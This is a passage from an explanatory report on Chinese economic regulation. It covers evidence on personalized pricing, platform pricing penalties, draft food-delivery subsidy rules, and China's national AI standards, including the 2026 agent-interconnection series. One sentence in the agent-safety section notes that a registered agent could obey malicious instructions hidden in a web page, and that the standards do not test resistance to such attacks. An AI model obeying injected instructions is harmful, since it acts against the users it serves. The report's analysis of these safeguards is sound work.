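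A controlled test could reduce the uncertainty. Investigators could create many accounts with the same coupons and membership level but different purchase histories, then look up the same room from all of them at once. Repeating the test over several days and swapping phones between the accounts should average out changes in demand and differences between devices. A consistent gap would suggest that purchase history affected the price. Investigators would still need the platform's records to learn what the algorithm predicted and who designed it to do so.

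### How common personalized prices are

Many people in China suspect companies of algorithmic price discrimination. In a 2020 online survey by the newspaper Nandu's antitrust research group, half the responses concerned misuse of personal data and a fifth concerned this practice, according to Wang. The problem seemed especially common in online travel. In March 2026 Li Dexiang, a member of the national legislature, said he and his wife had paid different prices for the same flight and cabin when they bought tickets at the same time on different phones. A guesthouse owner who let Trip.com set his prices told reporters that he compared prices on two phones when he booked rooms himself.

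These accounts show what customers believe or have noticed, but not whether the price differences came from personalized pricing, coupons or changes in demand. Wang writes that the investigation of Trip.com also touched on price discrimination between customers, but the final decision did not penalize it.

Price tests outside China have found small differences. Britain's competition authority reported in 2018 that only 6% of the prices in the markets it examined varied, by less than 1.6% on average, which would be under 8 yuan on a 500-yuan room. The authority warned that its test was narrow. It covered few markets and considered only one customer trait at a time, so it could have missed an algorithm that combined several. The figures are also old and come from Britain, so they are weak evidence about Chinese travel apps in 2026.

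There is better evidence that companies can profit from changing how they set prices. In 2015 the American recruitment site ZipRecruiter, which had charged employers a flat $99 a month, offered new customers random prices from $19 to $399. It used the results to set prices between $249 and $399, and earned 84% more revenue than under the flat fee. But every new price was at least two and a half times the old one, so much of the gain may have come from charging everyone more.

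ZipRecruiter did not go on to give every customer an individual price. Wang attributes this partly to changing data, competition from LinkedIn and fear that customers would find such prices unfair. Similar pressures may restrain Chinese platforms, though these pressures are weaker where customers cannot compare prices.

Economists also disagree about whether personalized prices are harmful. If a hotel charges everyone 500 yuan, someone who can pay only 400 stays at home. If the hotel can identify that person and charge them 400, both gain, as long as the price covers the hotel's costs. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, who ran the ZipRecruiter trial, estimated that more than 60% of customers would pay less under personalized pricing. The trial used real customers and real prices, so Wang is too quick to dismiss such findings as products of economic models. But a result for employers buying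 job advertisements may not hold for tourists booking rooms.

Wang's stronger argument is that personalized prices are secret. Everyone can see who qualifies for a student discount, but a customer given a secret price cannot tell whether it is a discount or a surcharge. Wang proposes that platforms disclose whether they have personalized a price and which main factors they used. Customers might even have a right to learn what others paid. Since November 2025, New York State has required a notice telling customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. China requires sellers to publish their rules for charging different prices, which may give customers more information but is easier to overlook than a notice beside the price.

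### Enforcement and penalties

The agencies began with warnings. The day before the pricing rules took effect, they announced that they had met with platforms and found problems with some companies' pricing, according to CCPIT's *China prepares for new online platform price rules* (2026). In June, Beijing's market regulator summoned five large e-commerce platforms over their price war. The rules favor this approach by letting officials issue reminders and question companies, and by exempting minor, harmless violations that a company corrects promptly.

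Fines depend largely on the older laws that the rules elaborate on. Under the revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, platforms that force merchants to sell below cost normally face fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, with a maximum of 2 million yuan, the same maximum as in the E-Commerce Law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). Trip.com's antitrust fine alone was more than 1,700 times that maximum.

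Regulators across China handled 1,932 cases of online unfair competition in 2025 and collected 71.53 million yuan in fines and confiscated gains, or about 37,000 yuan per case, 第一财经 reported. Such cases can also protect a platform's software. One from Xinxiang, in Henan province, ended in January 2026 with a fine for a firm that had disrupted a platform's review algorithm. The pricing rules instead address platforms and merchants that use algorithms against others.

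### Food-delivery subsidies

In June 2026, SAMR went beyond hidden or forced prices and proposed limits on discounts that customers could see and generally liked. Food-delivery platforms had been fighting a subsidy war since 2025. From April to December of that year, the three largest spent an additional 156.8 billion yuan on marketing, according to CCTV News, so a 2-million-yuan fine would equal about five minutes of their extra spending.

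Restaurants paid for many of the discounts. In *叫停“倒贴抢市场” 外卖新规剑指平台内卷* (2026), 北京商报 describes an order for a meal listed at 42.90 yuan. The restaurant covered 27.90 yuan of the discount, the platform covered 14.99 and the customer paid 0.01. Restaurants that refused to take part risked losing traffic and orders.

人民日报 reported on a Beijing restaurant whose 28-yuan pork dish cost about 15.80 yuan to make. After a platform put the dish into a promotion, the restaurant received 9.90 yuan per order. It sold about 1,000 in ten days and lost more than 5,000 yuan. Beijing's regulator found that some platforms could change prices and add promotions without asking, once a restaurant had signed an agreement that let the platform manage its shop.

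SAMR published ten draft rules on 17 June. They would ban platforms from using large, long-running subsidies to restrict competition, from forcing restaurants to participate, and from making restaurants or couriers bear the cost. Subsidies could not lead restaurants to sell below cost. Platforms would have to announce a campaign at least seven days in advance and disclose its funding and expected effect on the market, as Li reports in *China targets food-delivery subsidies with proposed disclosure rules* (2026). Afterwards, they would have to publish an assessment of the results.

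SAMR said the subsidy war harms consumers as well as restaurants and couriers, even though it makes meals cheaper, Xinhua reported. An official had explained in April that merchants who must accept very low prices cut their costs, and quality suffers. People's Daily supports this with SAMR figures showing that food-delivery complaints rose 14.1% in 2025 to 505,000, nearly 52% of which concerned food safety.

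The complaint figures are weak evidence that subsidies reduced quality. Discounts also increase orders, and if orders grew by more than 14.1%, complaints per order fell. SAMR has a stronger case against platforms forcing restaurants to take part in discounts. Banning this would still let platforms fund discounts themselves, and restaurants could decide whether to contribute.

The limits on voluntary subsidies carry a greater risk for consumers. The draft tells platforms to use lawful funds "such as" their own operating profits. If officials interpret this strictly, an established platform could subsidize meals from its profits while a new competitor that relied on investors could not. The seven-day notice may also weaken competition, because rivals could prepare to match a discount before it starts, reducing the first platform's gain from offering it. Liu Dingding, an industry analyst quoted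 in Yin's *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms* (2026), argues instead that the rules would protect smaller platforms from rivals that can afford larger losses.

Meituan, JD.com and Alibaba's Taobao delivery service endorsed the draft within a day. The subsidy war had cost the three companies about 173 billion yuan in profits in 2025, according to CCTV News, so their support is unsurprising and does not show that customers would be better off. The consultation closed on 17 July, and SAMR said it would revise the draft and issue the final rules quickly.

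## National standards for AI

Standards let SAMR act while engineers are still designing a system, whereas antitrust cases and pricing rules deal mostly with software already in use. A national standard is a technical document that SAMR approves under its second name, SAC. It may set out how to test a chatbot, how large a warning label must be, or the format for requests between programs. Most of these standards are voluntary, so their effect depends largely on who else relies on them.

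### Mandatory, recommended and guidance standards

The prefix of a standard shows its legal force. *GB*, from the Chinese for "national standard", marks a mandatory standard. China's Standardization Law reserves mandatory standards for matters such as health, safety, national security and the environment, and companies may not make, sell or import products that fail to meet them. *GB/T* marks a recommended standard, which companies do not have to follow. *GB/Z* marks a guidance document, which SAC uses for technology that is changing too fast for a settled standard.

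Few national standards are mandatory. 第一财经 reported that SAMR announced 338 standards in August 2026, and 央视网 (2026), the state broadcaster's website, reported another 298 in September. Only 42 of the 636 were mandatory, including several on fuel, mining equipment and fire protection.

A voluntary standard can become hard to avoid. If a city's tender for office software requires agents that meet a GB/Z document, any company that wants the contract has to comply. A company that publicly claims its product meets a GB/T standard must also ensure that it does. Regulators can have a similar effect. In December 2025 SAC published three recommended standards on large AI models, covering general requirements, testing and service quality. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) explains that the drafters wrote them to support existing regulations on synthetic content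 and generative AI. A developer may show that its model complies with those regulations in another way, but it would then have to persuade officials that its own test is as good.

### Who writes the standards

A ministry, institute or company proposes a project, and SAC decides whether to add it to the national plan. A technical committee of officials, researchers and company engineers then writes a draft, collects comments, reviews the revised text and submits it for approval. SAC approves, numbers and publishes the final version. For a mandatory standard, the ministry in charge of the subject organizes the drafting.

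The drafters also have to explain their choices in a form that accompanies the draft. They must compare the draft with foreign standards, describe any tests, disclose patents and say how they settled major disagreements. 中国测绘科学研究院's *《地理实体空间身份编码规则》编制说明* (2023), the form for a standard on identity codes for geographic features, shows these requirements. SAC had put that project in its plan in 2020, and the drafters were still collecting comments in August 2023.

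Most AI standards come from a subcommittee called TC 28/SC 42. Its parent, TC 28, covers information technology. MIIT administers TC 28 and guides it jointly with SAC, according to SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026*. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which works under MIIT, runs the subcommittee's secretariat.

A separate committee, TC 260, handles cybersecurity and works closely with the CAC. In January 2026 its secretariat circulated a draft guide to the secure use of AI, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). CESI heads the list of drafters, which also includes a CAC technical center, two state banks, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the fintech company Ant Group. The guide ranks below a national standard and does not need SAMR's approval.

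SAMR mainly influences which projects go ahead, which of the three kinds of standard a document becomes, and when a voluntary standard becomes mandatory. MIIT and the CAC steer the content in their fields, and companies supply much of the wording. 科技日报's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026) reports that Inspur, a business software company, said its experience with agents had gone into clauses of the 2026 agent standards. Alibaba Cloud employees were the main drafters of a proposed standard on the risks of generative AI. SAMR fined their parent company 18 billion yuan in 2021, so it depends for technical knowledge on some of the companies it investigates.

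### The agent standards of 2026

An *AI agent* is a program that can plan and carry out a task, for example by searching websites, filling in forms or giving part of the work to another agent. Agents from different companies often cannot work together because they describe themselves, prove their identity and exchange messages in different ways. GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven guidance documents, proposes a common method for all three.

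SAMR issued the series on 22 May 2026, according to a catalog entry for its second part, *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026). It presented the series at a press conference on 26 June. The seven projects had entered the national plan only in 2025. MIIT guided the work and CESI organized it. The financial newspaper 证券时报 (2026) reported that more than 70 companies, universities and institutes took part, and that the drafters received over 600 public comments and built a prototype to check the core functions.

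Zhu Meina, deputy head of SAMR's department for technical standards, said at the press conference that guidance documents suited a young industry because they could accommodate several technical approaches and leave room for mistakes. American companies had already released competing protocols. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI models to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other.

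### How one agent finds and calls another

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) describes the standards in enough detail to trace how two companies' agents would interact. For example, a customer's personal assistant might need to book a table for six on Friday through another company's restaurant reservation agent.

Part 1 describes the architecture, which has five domains. In this example, the customer is in the user domain and both agents are in the agent domain. The management service domain issues and checks identities. The interconnection service domain keeps descriptions of agents, helps them find each other and routes their messages. The restaurant's reservation system is in the resource access domain.

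The restaurant agent needs an identity before it can take bookings. Its maker applies to a registration provider, which verifies the agent, opens an account, assigns an identity code and issues digital credentials that let the agent prove the code is its own. Part 2 covers the code, which is unique to the agent. Part 3 covers the account and credentials, including how the provider updates, suspends, restores or revokes them.

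The maker then registers a description of what the agent can do, as Part 4 specifies. For example, the agent might book tables at restaurants in Beijing for up to 20 people. Under Part 5, the customer's assistant searches these descriptions through a discovery service. *ACPs* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar but separate design that illustrates how such a search could work. In that design, the assistant can ask in ordinary language or fill in set fields, and the service compares the meaning of the request with the registered descriptions.

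The assistant finds the restaurant agent, and they check each other's identity before exchanging anything else. The restaurant agent also checks the assistant's permissions. Part 6 governs their conversation, which may be one-to-one, in a group or both. If the customer also wants a taxi, the assistant could form a group with a taxi agent. In the design by Liu and colleagues, the assistant divides the task, the agents negotiate the details, and the assistant consults the customer if something goes wrong, such as the restaurant being full at seven. Finally, the restaurant agent books the table by calling the reservation system, using the process and data formats in Part 7.

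Agent discovery could revive a problem seen at Trip.com. If 50 agents can book a table, the one the discovery service lists first will probably get most of the work. MIIT says Part 5 covers the discovery process but mentions no rule for fair ranking. A company that ran both a discovery service and its own restaurant agent would have a reason to list its own agent first. If it did, SAMR would have to rely on the competition laws, because the agent standards carry no penalties.

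### What the agent standards require on tracing and safety

SAMR says the series establishes unified identity checks and tracing throughout the process (赵, 2026, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*). The identity code provides a basis for this. If the restaurant agent books 40 tables under false names, the restaurant can report the code, and the registration provider can find the account behind it and revoke the credentials. Other agents that check credentials should then refuse to deal with that agent.

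Even after identifying which agent made the bookings, investigators would need records of the messages and of each agent's actions to find out why. The restaurant agent may have been faulty, or the customer's assistant may have sent it false requests. Zhu said SAMR would speed up work on a separate standard for auditing agents, so the seven documents probably leave much of this record-keeping unsettled.

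The seven parts deal with safety mainly by checking an agent's identity and permissions. These checks can keep out an impostor, but a registered agent can still misunderstand a request or obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page. As MIIT describes them, none of the parts tests how well an agent resists such attacks or specifies when it must ask a person before acting.

GB/Z 185 is not the only Chinese identity system for agents. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a working system in which CNNIC, the registry for China's internet domain names, issues the identifiers. It builds on the Ministry of Public Security's online identity service, which can confirm to a website that a user is genuine without revealing who the user is. The system is meant to make agents traceable while keeping their owners anonymous in ordinary use, because a permanent code on everything an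 agent does could also expose a great deal about its owner. 第一财经 reported that Han Xia, who helps lead an advisory committee at MIIT, said in early July that protocols for identifying agents were still not unified, although SAMR had presented its standards about a week earlier.

Companies do not have to follow these standards yet. More than 50 were testing them by late June, and registration providers had issued over 2,000 identity codes by late July, according to 央视新闻's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). In May the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly called for wider use of the agent standards. SAMR plans to make the identity code standards mandatory after the trials, and SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* warns that every agent operating in China may then need a code.

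### Mandatory standards for AI labels and automated driving

GB 45438-2025 is a mandatory standard for labeling AI-generated content. It took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a regulation from the CAC and three other agencies. The regulation requires AI services and online platforms to label such content, and the standard specifies how.

China's national standard for labeling AI-generated content requires two kinds of label. People can see or hear the first kind. On a picture, the height of the label's text must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side. A video must show its label for at least two seconds at the start. The second kind is stored in the file's metadata, where software can read it, and records that AI produced the content and which service provided it.

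These labeling requirements are much easier to enforce than a general duty to be transparent, because an inspector can measure the label's lettering or check the metadata. They are also easy to evade, since someone can crop the visible label out of a picture, and a screenshot usually loses the original metadata. The standard is therefore more effective with companies that want to comply than against people who set out to deceive.

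The other mandatory example is the set of safety requirements for automated driving systems, part of a batch of standards that SAMR announced in August 2026. According to 第一财经, the requirements cover design, development and testing, and aim to reduce accidents caused by a system failing or misjudging traffic. Because a driving error may kill someone, SAMR has a stronger reason to impose requirements before the technology has settled than it does for agents that handle tasks such as booking a table.

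### Grading devices and measuring AI

On 8 May 2026 SAMR, MIIT and the Ministry of Commerce published GB/Z 177-2026, nine guidance documents for grading how intelligent a device is. They cover phones, computers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits, speakers and earphones. The grades run from L1 to L4, though the drafters have left L4 undefined until the technology matures. SESEC's *AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Standards Published for Consumer Products* explains that the labels are the same for every product but the tests differ, so an L2 earphone does not have to do what an L2 phone does.

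The grades should help shoppers recognize products that are advertised as "smart" but are not. Officials also intend them to support subsidies and similar policies, according to 第一财经's *2025年至今我国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准* (2026), and MIIT plans a product catalog based on them. If a subsidy went only to devices graded L2 or higher, manufacturers would have to seek a grade even though the standard is voluntary.

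All such tests depend on reliable measurement. A grade is of little use to a buyer if one laboratory rates a speaker L1 and another rates the same speaker L2. In May SAMR and the NDRC issued guidelines on AI metrology, the science of measurement applied to AI. The guidelines cover six areas of work, including core technology, technical standards for measurement and a measurement services industry, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). They are a plan for building measurement capacity and do not set a pass mark for AI products.

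### The number of standards

In 2024 MIIT, the CAC, the NDRC and SAC set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026. They also wanted China to help write at least 20 international standards, according to *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's CSET. From 2025 to June 2026, SAC issued more than 40 national standards. China has very likely passed the 50-standard target, because the target also counts industry standards, which ministries issue for their own sectors, and the September batch included 47 more national standards on AI, voice interaction and smart services.

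The total is a poor measure of how much of AI the standards cover. The agent and device series alone have 16 documents, which could be more than a third of the 40 if SAC counted each part separately. SAMR and MIIT are running a program of 146 national projects that will add more standards, including safety standards for AI in finance, education and health care.

By November 2026, China was leading work on 78 international AI standards in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), according to *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (王, 2026). Of these, 29 deal with general subjects such as data governance and safety, and 49 with particular industries such as smart manufacturing. China has also put forward what Xinhua calls the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI.

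Leading a project means organizing its drafting, and other countries still have to vote for the result, so the 78 projects are not necessarily finished standards. According to SESEC, Chinese experts had led six published standards in the main ISO and IEC committee for AI by December 2025 and were working on five more. The figure of 78 covers many more committees, including those for smart cities and logistics.

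### Industrial influence or interoperability?

European observers tend to see China's AI standards as industrial policy. SESEC describes them as a way to build a self-sufficient domestic industry and shape technical rules abroad. China's leaders took a similar view in their 2021 outline for standardization, *国家标准化发展纲要*, which says standards should do more to raise the country's overall competitiveness.

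The way committees work gives this view some support. Siemens was the only foreign company to help write the first two standards on large AI models. The proposed standard on generative AI risks uses the framework of an ISO project that China also leads, but the drafters expected to change the technical content too much for it to count as an adoption of the ISO text. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the standard before ISO finished its own, partly to gain a first-mover advantage.

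Chinese institutions are also proposing ideas abroad that resemble those in the agent standards. In May 2026, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Huawei and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, submitted a draft titled *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway* to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft's "Agent Domain" and "Interconnection Services Domain" closely resemble two of the five domains in GB/Z 185. Another draft, which the IETF (2026) posted in February, defines an "Agent Identity Code". But anyone may submit such a draft, so neither shows that the IETF supports the Chinese approach.

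The case for interoperability is strong too. If ten companies each build a separate connection to every other company's agents, they need 45 connections. With a common standard, each company adapts its agents only once. Fan Kefeng, vice president of CESI, said common methods for describing and finding agents would greatly lower the technical barrier for small and medium-sized companies, 证券时报 reported. Identity also matters to safety researchers outside China. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the Chinese documents on identity codes and identity management.

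Both views can be right, because a standard that saves work for everyone still gives an advantage to whoever wrote it. Huawei helped draft the agent series and joined the first trials in December 2025, so it had months to adapt its products before SAMR published the text. The effect on foreign companies will depend on the terms of the mandatory identity code. The code will have little effect on them if they can register as easily as Chinese companies and keep using A2A or MCP. If registration requires a Chinese partner or a different protocol, they may have to build a separate version of their agents for China or leave the market.
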